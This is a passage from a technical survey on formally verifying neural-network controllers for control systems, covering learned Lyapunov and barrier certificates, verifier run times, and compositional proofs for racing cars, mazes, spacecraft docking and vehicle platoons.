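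The box starts small. At regular intervals, the program simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and extends the box to include the furthest states that the successful ones reach. This helps with systems that must move away from the target before they can reach it, such as a pendulum that swings back and forth to build up speed.

After this first stage, almost all trajectories from the estimated region converge, but the certificate still has small errors. A second stage removes these errors with counterexample-guided synthesis, which finds violations by gradient search. An extra penalty keeps the certificate close to its earlier shape.

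Li and colleagues tested whether both stages were necessary by leaving out parts of the method on the cart-pole and the six-variable quadrotor. No controller passed even a simulation test when they replaced guided sampling with random sampling, or when they skipped the first stage and kept the growing box. When they skipped the second stage, every controller passed in simulation, but gradient searches found violations of the certificate every time. The full method passed both kinds of test in every run, and the verifier also proved all the cart-pole controllers correct.

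### What has a proof and what does not

The reported regions are much larger than those of earlier methods, but the evidence behind them becomes weaker as the number of variables grows:

| Strongest check that succeeded | Systems | State variables |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Oscillator, double integrator, two pendulums, two path-following vehicles | 2 |
| Formal proof | Cart-pole | 4 |
| Gradient search found no violation | Planar aircraft, planar quadrotor, ducted fan | 6 |
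| Simulated trajectories all converged | Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 |

The formal proofs exclude a small set around the target, because the learned certificate is not exactly zero there. They show that every trajectory from the certified region enters this set in finite time and never leaves it, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the target.

For the cart-pole, the certified region has a volume of 306, compared with 0.93 for the one successful run of CT-BaB. Part of this 330-fold difference comes from the growing box. In Shi and colleagues' own experiments, the cart-pole box had a volume of 16, so no certified region could have been larger than that.

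Li and colleagues report a region more than 150,000 times larger than earlier ones for the six-variable quadrotor, but they have no proof that it is a region of attraction. They did prove that the quadrotor cannot leave one level set of the certificate. That proof took 58 hours, although the verifier only had to show that the energy decreases within an extremely thin band around the set. The quadrotor could still, in principle, move around inside the set forever without settling into a hover.

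For the 12-variable quadrotor, longer gradient searches still often found states where the certificate was wrong. More than one million simulated trajectories all converged, so the controller probably works well from most of the region. But the certificate does not meet the conditions for a proof, so a better verifier would reject it.

### How α,β-CROWN compares with dReal

Many earlier methods for continuous-time systems used dReal, the solver behind the 2019 work. Li and colleagues ran both tools on their trained controllers:

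| System | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 10.9 hours | 3.9 seconds |
| Double integrator | 6.0 minutes | 3.0 seconds |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 24.7 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 28.5 minutes | 3.9 seconds |
| Path following, wide steering range | 1.9 minutes | 3.8 seconds |
| Path following, narrow steering range | 2.4 minutes | 3.7 seconds |
| Cart-pole | no result | 21.2 hours |

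For systems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN is between 30 and 10,000 times faster than general solvers. Its times are almost the same for all six systems, probably because most of each run is spent starting the program. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues attribute the speed advantage mainly to graphics processors.

The increase from 4 seconds to 21 hours comes partly from the two extra variables and partly from continuous time. In discrete time, the verifier compares V at two states, whereas in continuous time it has to bound ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)), the rate at which V changes, and linear bounds on products are often loose. α,β-CROWN also adds each step of the gradient calculation to the function it bounds, which makes that function larger. CT-BaB's discrete-time cart-pole took only 2.7 seconds to verify, but its certified region was also more than 200 times smaller, and it had been trained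 to be easy to verify.

### Certificates with built-in properties

Two papers from 2026 make the proof easier by restricting the certificate, while the controller remains an ordinary or nearly ordinary network. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses networks whose structure makes the certificate V positive away from the target, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases.

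Their most successful certificate is V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that changes distances by a factor between μ and ν. It follows that

(μ²/2)‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x‖².

With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, V lies between one eighth of the squared distance from the target and two times that squared distance. The lower bound makes V positive, and the two bounds together keep the level sets from becoming long and thin. Another of their designs uses a network that is always convex, plus a small term that grows with distance. Yang and colleagues' certificates are also positive by construction, but do not limit how steep the network can become.

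Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested the designs on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, each with two state variables. After training, they extended the verified box outwards one ring at a time without changing the networks. For the pendulum, the structured certificate gave an average certified area of 821, compared with 324 for a plain quadratic function. For the vehicle, the quadratic function did better, with 56 compared with 24. Reducing ν from 16 to 1 increased the pendulum's area from 232 to 1,511 in a test with one training run per value. A more flexible certificate is therefore not always better, at least for simple systems.

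These proofs also leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, so they do not show that the system converges to the target exactly.

Wei and colleagues limit how steep both the controller and the certificate can be. The advantage is that simple formulas bound the certificate's curvature if its layers cannot stretch distances and its activation functions are smooth. The certificate is zero at the target by construction, but the verifier still has to prove that it is positive elsewhere.

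In one dimension, suppose that an interval has centre m and half-width r, and that the function Φ has slope at most K and curvature at most H. If the verifier knows only K, the best lower bound it can give is Φ(m) − Kr. If it also uses the slope at the centre, it can give

Φ(m) − |Φ′(m)|r − ½Hr².

Halving the interval halves the uncertainty in the first bound but quarters it in the second. Wei and colleagues' worst-case proof implies that, with six variables, ten times more precision can take a million times as many boxes with the first kind of bound, but only a thousand times as many with the second.

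Their proofs allow for disturbances of a known maximum size. The energy has to fall even when the disturbance pushes in the worst direction. This is impossible very close to the target, so the proofs guarantee that the system ends up near the target and stays there. The disturbances in the larger examples are very small. The wind on their six-variable quadrotor can accelerate it by at most 0.003 metres per second squared, about one three-thousandth of gravity.

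Wei and colleagues verified all six of their systems. Proving that the energy falls took less than a second for a pendulum, 13 seconds for a cart-pole, 8.4 minutes for the quadrotor and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight state variables. dReal did not finish within 6 hours on the quadrotor or 12 hours on the arm. α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds on the pendulum but stopped with errors on the other five systems, so the experiments do not show how quickly it could verify them without those errors.

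The quadrotor result is a full continuous-time proof for six variables, which the two-stage method did not achieve. But Wei and colleagues' quadrotor stays within a box with a volume of 1.5, where it tilts by at most 17 degrees, while Li and colleagues' unproved region for a similar quadrotor has a volume of several million. Wei and colleagues also start from a linear-quadratic regulator, because training from random weights often fails for the larger systems.

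## Dividing a task among separately verified controllers

A Lyapunov proof shows that a system settles at one target, but many tasks have several stages. A racing car takes one bend after another, and a warehouse robot may cross six rooms to deliver a parcel. A single network for the whole task has to learn every stage at once, and a reachability proof has to cover the whole run. The over-approximation of the reachable states grows along the way, so a verifier that can handle one bend may fail on a full lap.

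The alternative is to split the task into short subtasks, train a controller for each, and verify each controller separately. The networks can be smaller because each has less to learn. The proofs have short horizons and can run in parallel, and engineers can tell from a failed proof which controller to retrain. Verified controllers can also be reused. A controller verified for a right-hand bend on one track needs no new proof for the same bend on another.

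### Entry sets and exit sets

Separate proofs add up to a proof of the whole task only if the controllers fit together. Each controller therefore has a contract, which consists of an *entry set* and an *exit set* of states. Two conditions have to hold:

1. From every state in its entry set, the controller reaches its exit set within a limited time and stays safe on the way.
2. The exit set lies inside the entry set of the next controller.

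Suppose one controller brings a robot to within 20 centimetres of a doorway, and the next works from anywhere within 50 centimetres of it. The second can then always take over from the first. If every verified controller in a chain hands over to the next in this way, then by induction the whole chain is safe and completes the task, however long it is.

Contracts come from software verification, where programmers prove that if a *precondition* holds before a piece of code runs, a *postcondition* holds afterward. They make it possible to verify each stage of a run without considering what happens in the others. Xiong and Jagannathan's schedules of linear controllers also divide a run into stages, but a clock triggers each switch and one search covers the whole schedule.

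If the order of the subtasks is not known in advance, each controller's exit set has to lie inside the entry set of every controller that might come next.

### A racing car on any track

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, used such contracts for a simulated F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. The car drives at up to 2.4 metres per second along a track 1.5 metres wide and must not touch the walls. Its state has four variables, two for position and one each for heading and speed. The controller's only input is 21 distances from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams, and it sets the steering angle ten times a second.

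The tracks consist of five kinds of segment, or *modes*: a straight, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. The segments can come in any order, and five contracts cover all 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) possible sequences of 20 segments.

Ivanov and colleagues trained one network for the 90-degree right turn and another for the 120-degree right turn. Left turns use the same networks with mirrored lidar readings and steering, and straight segments use the 90-degree network.

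The car also has to work out which segment it is in. Six more networks, together called the *mode predictor*, do this from the lidar readings. The predictor can be wrong, because the lidar reaches only 5 metres and a sharp turn further away looks like a straight. The verifier therefore analyses the predictor together with the driving networks, so the proof also covers what the car does while the wrong network is steering.

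A program can propose the entry and exit sets automatically. It simulates the car from many states and searches for the smallest boxes consistent with the results. If a run starts in an entry box, the corresponding exit box must include the state where it ends. If a run crashes, the entry box must exclude the state where it started. The program enlarges the boxes until both rules hold for every run, or reports that no boxes can satisfy them. A verifier must then prove that these boxes are correct, since simulation only suggests them.

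The resulting entry box is a strip only 8 centimetres wide near the middle of the track, and the car's heading can vary by only about a third of a degree. Each controller also has to leave the car in an equally narrow strip at the end of its segment.

Straights can be any length above a minimum, and one finite run cannot cover them all, so Ivanov and colleagues used induction here too. They proved that the car reaches a particular set of headings, speeds and positions across the track, and that from there it always returns to this set further along the track. In between, it may leave the set but stays in a larger safe one.

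### How long the car's proofs took

Verisig, the verifier used for this work, converts the networks into a form that the reachability analyser Flow* can combine with the car's motion. The analyser often has to follow two cases because the computed set of positions is wide enough for a laser beam to hit either of two walls. Ivanov and colleagues kept the sets narrow by cutting each entry box into pieces and verifying each piece separately.

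A further complication is that the controller runs only every 0.1 seconds, so the car may be up to 24 centimetres into a new segment before it can react. Allowing for this delay makes the entry box longer:

| Segment | Pieces, delay ignored | Average time per piece | Pieces, delay included | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 20 | 2.2 hours | 1,000 | 5.8 hours |
| 90-degree left | 20 | 2.4 hours | 1,000 | 7.1 hours |
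| 120-degree right | 20 | 3.0 hours | 1,000 | 12.2 hours |
| 120-degree left | 20 | 2.9 hours | 1,000 | 11.4 hours |

With the delay included, the four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation, or about 19 days on Ivanov and colleagues' 80-core machine if each piece occupied one core. Without the delay, the total would have been 208 hours, so lengthening the entry box in one direction increased the work 175-fold. The straights needed only 20 pieces of about an hour each for the first part and a single piece of about two minutes for the repeating part.

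Ivanov and colleagues have no verification time for an undivided lap because none of the single networks they trained for the whole track, with up to 256 neurons per layer, completed a lap safely. They acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked. Even then, verification would have been very hard. The analysis of a piece of a 90-degree right turn split into about eight branches on average. If each branch split into eight more at the next turn, ten turns would produce about a billion branches. With contracts, the analysis starts again from a single box at each turn.

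Dividing the track did not make the lidar any easier to analyse. Verifying the two right turns took about 18,000 hours with lidar, compared with 3.6 hours in total when the controller received exact distances to the corners and the car's exact heading instead.

### Dividing a required success rate

The racing car's contracts allow no failures. When actions have random effects, a controller may be unable to guarantee success, so the requirement is stated as a probability of success. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to divide such a requirement among subtasks.

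In the paper's main example, an agent must cross a labyrinth and reach a goal with probability at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the attempt. At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of taking a different action from the one it chose. The designer supplies 12 subtasks, such as crossing a particular room, each with a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit.

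A *parametric Markov decision process* describes how the subtasks connect at a high level. In this model, each action leads to the next state with some probability, and some of these probabilities are unknowns. The states are the points where one controller hands over to another. Choosing controller c leads to its exit point with probability p_c and to a failure state with probability 1 − p_c. An optimiser then looks for the lowest values of p_c for which some route reaches the goal with probability 0.95. These values become the training targets for the controllers.

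For five subtasks in sequence with equal targets p, the calculation is

p⁵ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/5) ≈ 0.9898.

Suppose a task is divided into five subtasks that must all succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently. For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each controller has to succeed about 98.98% of the time if all are equally reliable. With ten subtasks, the figure rises to 99.49%. Five controllers that each succeed 98% of the time complete the whole task only 90.4% of the time.

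The targets change if a controller cannot meet them. In the labyrinth, the optimiser first chose the shortest route, which passes through the lava rooms, and set a target success rate of 0.97 for the first of them. After 500,000 training steps, that controller had reached only 0.88, so no route through the room could achieve 0.95, however good the other controllers were. The optimiser took 0.88 as an upper limit and switched to a longer route that avoids the lava. This route has five subtasks, each with a target of 0.99, which matches the calculation above after rounding.

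Training the divided system took fewer than 2 million steps in total, compared with about 30 million for a single network. In a version with continuous motion, the divided system met the requirement after 450,000 steps, while a single network still had not met it after 13 million. Neary and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair, because the single network did not know the entry and exit points.

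They also reused controllers in new labyrinths built from the same rooms. For the last of four labyrinths, the model predicted that existing controllers would meet the requirement, so the system needed no further training.

### Estimated success rates are not proofs

Neary and colleagues proved that the whole system succeeds at least as often as the high-level model predicts, provided that each p_c is a true lower bound from every entry state. However, they estimated the p_c values from 300 test runs of each controller, starting from randomly chosen entry states.

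Even if a controller succeeds in all 300 test runs, the result shows, at 95% confidence, only that its success rate is above 99.0%. This barely meets a target of 98.98%, and a single failure would lower the bound to about 98.4%. The uncertainty also accumulates across subtasks. If five controllers each succeeded in all 300 runs, a simple way of combining the results would show, at the same confidence, only that the overall success rate is above about 92.6%.

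These figures are also averages over entry states, whereas the theorem requires the figure for the worst entry state, which random sampling can miss. The labyrinth results are good evidence that the plans work, and the predicted success rates closely matched the observed ones. But these results are not proofs like those for the racing car.

### Certificates for random disturbances

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, replaced the estimates with proofs. Their systems follow

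xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ), ωₜ),

where ωₜ is a random disturbance with a known distribution. For each subtask, they train a controller together with a certificate called a *reach-avoid supermartingale*. This is a continuous function V of the state that meets four conditions for some numbers λ > 1 and ε > 0:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least λ in every unsafe state.
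4. In every state outside the target where V is at most λ, the expected value of V after one step is at least ε lower than its present value.

A supermartingale is a random quantity that is never expected to rise. The fourth condition is a probabilistic version of the Lyapunov condition, in which V may rise on some steps as long as it falls on average.

This limits the risk for the same reason that a gambler who starts with £1, never borrows, and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20. If the chance were higher, the gambler's expected wealth would be more than £1. Similarly, V starts at no more than 1 and reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ. V also cannot keep falling by ε forever without becoming negative, so a run that never reaches λ must eventually reach the target. The controller therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

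A single subtask with a 95% requirement needs a λ of 20. If five subtasks must meet that requirement together, each needs a λ of about 98, so V has to rise much more steeply between the starting states and the unsafe ones, which makes the certificate harder to find.

Žikelić and colleagues reduced the problem by proving a tighter bound from the same certificate. They showed that V also shrinks by a constant factor on average, which let them multiply the old bound on the probability of failure by a term that decays exponentially. Suppose that V shrinks by 1% per step on average and takes at least 50 steps to reach λ. The probability of failure is then at most 0.99⁵⁰/λ, or about 0.6/λ, so λ = 60 is enough, compared with 98 under the old bound.

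The subtasks come from a formal description of the task, such as "reach room A or room B, then room C, and never touch a wall". A program turns the description into a graph whose nodes are regions of the state space and whose edges are subtasks. It works forward from the start and trains a controller for an edge only when needed. Multiplying the lower bounds on each controller's probability of success along a route gives a lower bound on the probability of completing the whole task.

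In a nine-room maze with random disturbances, the method produced certified controllers for complex tasks, and the experiments showed that dividing the task was necessary. The guarantee requires known dynamics because a verifier must check how V changes on average throughout a region.

### Planning over rooms with unknown dynamics

The method in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) requires only a simulator and a map of how the rooms connect. For each exit direction, training produces a controller and a small finite model of what happens under that controller. The model groups similar situations into abstract states and predicts which state comes next. A planner uses these models to choose an exit in each room.

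The guarantee depends on how accurate the finite models are. Let L be the average error in a model's predicted probabilities, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Nobody can compute L exactly, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate it from simulated steps. The estimate is *probably approximately correct*, meaning that with probability at least 95%, the true L is at most 0.01 above it.

They then bound the error in the predicted value of a controller. Success after j steps has a value of γʲ, with γ = 0.99, so faster success has a higher value. The average difference between the predicted and true values is at most

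γL/(1 − γ) = 99L.

The reported figures for L range from 0.32 to 0.78, so this bound lies between 32 and 77. Because the values themselves are always between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 excludes nothing, and the theorem, though correct, guarantees nothing about these controllers' success. L would have to fall to about 0.01 before the bound became informative.

The experiments give better evidence of how well the method works. In an eight-room map in the video game *Doom*, the agent reached the goal in 89% of runs with 8 opponents at the start and 39% with 20. With 8 opponents, the predicted value was 0.242 and the observed value was 0.234. Predictions were less reliable in a simpler grid world. In one test with nine rooms, the predicted value was 0.434 and the observed value was 0.010, although the agent reached the goal in 70% of runs.

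Four controllers, one for each direction, handled every room. They kept working when the grid world grew from 9 rooms to 25, with success rates around 50%, but the rate fell to 3% with 49 rooms.

### Tasks that repeat for ever

The graphs of Žikelić and colleagues all have an end, but some tasks continue indefinitely, such as a robot's patrol of the same four rooms. In *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* (2025), Wang and Zhu extended the approach to such tasks by joining the contracts into a loop.

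One example is a car that shuttles between two points, A and B, on a hilly road. One controller drives from A to B and another drives back. The contracts have to limit the car's speed at each point as well as its position, because the second controller may not be able to handle a car that arrives at B too fast. A verifier checks that each controller meets its contract within a fixed number of steps. If every state the car can be in after a round trip lies inside the set of states where the trip began, these two finite proofs together guarantee that the car can repeat the trip indefinitely.

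When several loops satisfy the specification, a search picks the one with the fewest steps, because the car repeats the loop indefinitely. The search uses the length of the route to the loop only to break ties, so it would choose a 40-step loop that takes 100 steps to reach over a 41-step loop that takes 10 steps to reach.

The guarantee requires known dynamics and bounded disturbances, but it holds for every possible run rather than only with some probability. Wang and Zhu report that their controllers performed better than standard reinforcement learning and violated the specification less often.

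### Who chooses the subtasks

All of these methods start with information that an ordinary learning algorithm is not given. Ivanov and colleagues specified the five kinds of track segment, Neary and colleagues the entry and exit points, and Delgrange and colleagues the map. The other two methods derive their subtasks from a task description, but a person must write the description and define its regions. Supplying this information is reasonable for a building with rooms and doors, but much harder for a task such as walking over rough ground, where nobody knows which intermediate states would make good hand-over points.

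A poor choice can make a feasible task impossible to learn. Suppose that a middle region includes a pit from which the robot cannot climb out. A controller that reaches the pit has completed its subtask, but no later controller can continue. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, developed a program called AutoSpec that uses successful and failed runs to repair such mistakes. They tested its repairs one at a time in small mazes:

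| Problem | Repair | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target region includes a trap | Remove the parts that successful runs never reached | 15% | 85% |
| Shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Treat the area around past failures as unsafe | 30% | 75% |
| Route is too long for one controller | Add an intermediate target | 20% | 90% |
| Target is out of reach from some entry states | Keep only the part of the entry set where runs succeeded | 40% | 80% |

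AutoSpec can also add a detour through another region when the direct route is blocked.

Ambadkar and colleagues proved that the repairs are sound, meaning that any run that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfies the original. The proof covers only the specification; the controllers' success rates are estimates from 1,000 test runs. Shrinking an entry set also makes the previous subtask harder, because its controller must reach a smaller region.

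In randomly generated mazes with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the overall success rate from about 20% to about 60% and increased computing time from 240 to 390 seconds. But it needs some successful runs to learn from. In another 100-room test, one of two learning algorithms never completed certain subtasks, so AutoSpec could not repair them. No sound method can always find a repair when one exists because, as Ambadkar and colleagues explain, no algorithm can always decide for general continuous systems whether a controller reaches a region with the required probability.

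Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that agents build reusable models of this kind themselves as their environment changes. The proposal is a research agenda and not yet a working method.

### How entry sets grow

Even with well-chosen subtasks, the contracts may not fit together, because each stage's entry set must contain the whole over-approximated exit set of the previous stage. The next proof then starts from a larger set, which tends to make that stage's exit set larger too.

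Suppose that every segment of a track has the same entry width w, and that the computed exit width is 0.6w + 4 centimetres. The controller brings nearby trajectories closer together, which gives the factor 0.6, and the over-approximation adds 4 centimetres. The exit set fits inside the next entry set if

0.6w + 4 ≤ w,

so w must be at least 10 centimetres. If the factor is 0.9, w must be at least 40 centimetres. If the factor is 1 or more, no width works, even if the car would never hit a wall.

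A controller that will be part of a chain therefore has to stay safe and also bring the system back to a narrow set of states at the end of each stage. Partly for this reason, Ivanov and colleagues rewarded their networks for driving near the middle of the track. They tried three or four reward functions before the proofs succeeded.

### Why a working controller may have no valid split

If a controller always completes a task, the exact set of states in which it can arrive at a hand-over point is a valid entry set for the rest of the task. But a verifier can rarely compute this set, and a simpler set may include states that never occur.

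For example, suppose that a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and reaches a hand-over point either 20 metres from a wall at 10 metres per second or 40 metres away at 15 metres per second. It needs 10 metres to stop in the first state and 22.5 in the second, so it is safe in both. But any box that contains both states also contains the state 20 metres from the wall at 15 metres per second, from which the car cannot stop in time, so no box can serve as the entry set. A shape with a sloping edge would work, but it would complicate verification.

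A similar loss occurs when a contract ignores how likely each state is. Suppose the first controller ends in state A 99% of the time and in state B 1% of the time, and the second succeeds with probability 0.97 from A and 0.5 from B. The whole task succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.965, which meets a requirement of 95%. A single contract covering both states can guarantee only the lower probability, 50%. Separate contracts for A and B would solve the problem, but someone has to notice that they are needed.

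Splitting a task can also discard information that later stages need. Delgrange and colleagues describe a room that the agent can enter from either of two neighbouring rooms. It must then use the controller that heads up if it came from one, and the controller that heads right if it came from the other. A planner that tracks only the current room cannot always choose correctly. They proved that also tracking the previous room is enough for an optimal plan with a fixed set of controllers.

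All these methods divide a task over time, so each proof still has to include every state variable that matters during its stage. Shorter stages do not help much when a single step already involves too many variables, as in a network of interacting machines. Such a network needs a proof divided by component.

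## Dividing the proof across stages and connected subsystems

To use contracts, someone has to choose how to divide a task into stages. Two other approaches divide the certificate instead. In the first, engineers build a sequence of certificates that cover larger and larger regions around a goal. In the second, which applies to networks of interacting machines, they give each machine its own certificate, so that no single proof has to include every state variable.

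### A certificate for reaching a goal safely

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, verify controllers that must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states on the way. One neural network V does the work of both a Lyapunov function and a barrier function. For some constants α > β and ε > 0, it must meet three conditions:

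1. V is at most β in every starting state.
2. V is at least α in every unsafe state.
3. From every state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

These conditions resemble those for the supermartingales in the previous section, but V must fall at every step, not only on average. Every run therefore stays safe and eventually reaches the goal, though the proof gives almost no information about how soon. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so V could take ten million steps to fall by 1.

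A single certificate is hard to train for a large region because the third condition must hold throughout it. A larger region contains more kinds of motion and so needs larger networks, but the verifier can only handle small ones. Verifying the controller without a certificate would be even harder, because the verifier would need a copy of the network for every time step, and a typical run in their study takes at least 50 steps.

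*Certificate filtering* makes both training and verification easier. The goal and the unsafe region usually have simple descriptions, such as the inside or outside of a square. A filter tests whether the state is in either region and, if so, returns a fixed value of −10 for the goal or 1.2 for the unsafe region. The neural network supplies the value everywhere else. With β = 1 and α just above 1, the second condition is true by construction and needs no training or checking. The third condition also becomes easier to meet, because the filter prevents a step into the goal from raising V, which could happen if an untrained network gave some goal states a high value.

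### Handing over from outer to inner regions

Filtering alone had limited success, so Mandal and colleagues also divided the proof into stages. Training begins near the goal, where the first controller and its certificate cover a small region. The second controller starts from a larger region and is trained to reach the safe states where the first certificate is at most β, because the first controller provably reaches the goal from all of them. A third controller is trained to reach the region that the second certificate covers, and so on outwards.

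The controllers run in the reverse order. A simple program finds the innermost controller whose starting region contains the current state and runs it until the state enters that controller's target. It then switches to the next controller inwards. Each stage takes a finite number of steps, so the whole run does too.

In the racing-car proofs, a box around all the computed exit states had to fit inside the next entry box. Here the outer controller only has to enter the region covered by the inner certificate, which can have any shape. But the verifier has to analyse the outer controller, its certificate and the inner certificate together. Mandal and colleagues considered adding the regions of all the earlier certificates to the target, which would make it easier to reach but would add another network to the verifier's problem at every stage.

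### Docking a spacecraft

They tested the method on a two-dimensional task in which one spacecraft docks with another. ReachECO later repaired controllers for a similar task. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second at the docking point and rises by about 0.002 metres per second for each metre away from it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning easily produced controllers that docked, but many of them broke the speed limit. A network with two layers of 32 neurons docked in all 4,000 test runs but obeyed the limit in only 5% of them. A network with 64 neurons per layer docked and obeyed the limit in every run, but one with 200 per layer obeyed the limit in only 92% of runs.

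For the proofs, Mandal and colleagues used controllers with two layers of 20 neurons and certificates with two layers of 30. They ran the counterexample loop five times for each task and stopped any run after 12 hours. Without filtering, only one of 25 runs produced a verified controller, and that was for the smallest region. With filtering, the results were as follows:

| Width of starting square | Certificates | Runs that succeeded | Average time |
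|---|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
| 6 metres | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| 8 metres | 1 | 0 of 5 | none within 12 hours |
| 8 metres | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| 10 metres | 2 | 5 of 5 | 3.0 hours |
| 14 metres | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.8 hours |
| 18 metres | 4 | 5 of 5 | 4.4 hours |
| 22 metres | 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.7 hours |

The largest square has 13 times the area of the largest that a single certificate could cover, and its fastest complete proof took 5.7 hours. That time understates the total computation because it counts only the fastest of the five runs for each earlier stage.

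Using more stages did not always save time. For the 10-metre square, the fastest result took 1.8 hours with two certificates, 2.0 with three and 3.4 with four. Mandal and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the intermediate regions. The last stage of the 22-metre proof took at least 2.1 hours, while each of the others took about an hour or less, so enlarging the region further may become harder.

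Like contracts, the sequence does not reduce the number of variables in each proof.

### When each machine has its own certificate

A platoon of 50 vehicles, each with a position and a speed, has 100 state variables. A joint certificate for all of them is infeasible, but each vehicle reacts directly only to a few neighbours. Control theorists have long used this limited interaction to divide stability proofs.

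The basic idea is *input-to-state stability*. A subsystem has this property if it settles at its target when undisturbed and, under a continuing disturbance, stays within a distance of the target that depends on the size of the disturbance. For a vehicle in a platoon, the movements of its neighbours count as a disturbance.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train a neural certificate Vᵢ for each subsystem i. If xᵢ⁺ is the subsystem's next state, the condition is

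Vᵢ(xᵢ⁺) ≤ γᵢᵢVᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the neighbours j and dᵢ is an outside disturbance, such as wind. Each certificate must shrink, apart from a limited contribution from its neighbours and from outside. The numbers γ are called *gains*, and for every subsystem they must satisfy

γᵢᵢ + Σⱼ γᵢⱼ ≤ 1 − ε

with the same ε > 0. This is a *small-gain condition*, and it keeps the combined influence from building up.

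The proof takes only a few lines. Let M be the largest value of any certificate in the network at the moment, and let D be the largest disturbance. Every term Vⱼ is at most M, so after one step no certificate can exceed (1 − ε)M + ψD. After t steps, none can exceed

(1 − ε)ᵗM₀ + ψD/ε,

where M₀ is the largest value at the start. The number of subsystems does not appear in this bound, so it is the same for 5 vehicles and for 5,000.

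Suppose each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, with a gain of 0.6 on its own certificate and 0.3 on its neighbour's. The gains add up to 0.9, so the condition holds. If the leader's certificate stays at 1, the first follower's settles at or below 0.75, the next one's at or below 0.56, and the disturbance dies away along the chain. If the neighbour's gain is 0.5 instead, the bound grows by 25% with each vehicle and is more than nine times the leader's value at the tenth follower.

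Control theorists call a chain *string stable* if disturbances do not grow as they pass along it. In a platoon that is stable in the ordinary sense but not string stable, a small change of speed at the front can become a stop-and-go wave further back. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, proved that a network of fixed size is stable under a weaker condition. For constant gains, the matrix of gains between subsystems must have a spectral radius below 1, which means that repeatedly multiplying any vector by the matrix shrinks it to zero. A one-way chain always meets this condition, because no influence returns to the vehicle it came from. The chain with a neighbour's gain of 0.5 therefore settles once the disturbance stops, but the bound on how far the rear vehicles move in the meantime grows with the length of the chain.

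Zhou and colleagues' method learns the gains along with the certificates and rescales the gains so that they always add up to 1 − ε. Marabou then checks the other conditions one subsystem at a time, and any counterexamples go back into training.

### Sharing proofs between identical subsystems

Subsystems with the same dynamics and the same pattern of neighbours can share a certificate. In a star-shaped network, for example, several identical outer nodes connect only to a central hub. Zhou and colleagues prove that if such a network has any valid set of certificates, it also has one in which all the outer nodes use the same function, which they construct by taking the maximum of the original functions. The verifier then needs to check only the hub and one outer node.

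Sharing also lets a proof extend to a larger network. Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, showed this for trucks that measure the distances to the trucks in front and behind. In a platoon of five, the three middle trucks share one controller and one certificate, while the first and last have their own. In a longer platoon, every additional middle truck has the same surroundings as the third truck of the original five, so the same conditions hold for it, and the certificates for five trucks work for any larger number.

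Zhou and colleagues state their own transfer theorem more restrictively. It requires a one-to-one map from every member of the new system to members of the verified one, which is impossible if the new system is larger. As stated, the theorem therefore does not cover the move from a short platoon to a long one. The conclusion still holds if each vehicle's surroundings are matched separately, as Zhang and colleagues require, because the small-gain proof uses only the local conditions.

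Adding a subnetwork is easiest when influence runs one way. In a line of vehicles where each reacts only to the one ahead, for example, a new vehicle at the back does not affect the others. Their certificates remain valid, and the verifier has to check only how the new vehicle responds to the one in front of it. If vehicles also react to the one behind, the vehicle that used to be last has a new neighbour, and its old certificate no longer applies.

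### Platoons, drones and microgrids

Zhou and colleagues tested these methods on three kinds of system: platoons that mix automated and human-driven vehicles, formations of drones that follow a leader, and microgrids, which are small power networks whose inverters must keep to a common frequency. They stopped any attempt after four hours. The times below include both training and verification:

| System | Subsystems | Every subsystem handled separately | With shared proofs |
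|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 1,773 seconds | 1,108 seconds |
| Platoon | 50 | timed out | 1,108 seconds |
| Drones | 6 | timed out | 1,200 seconds |
| Drones | 20 | timed out | 1,210 seconds |
| Microgrid | 10 | timed out | 920 seconds |
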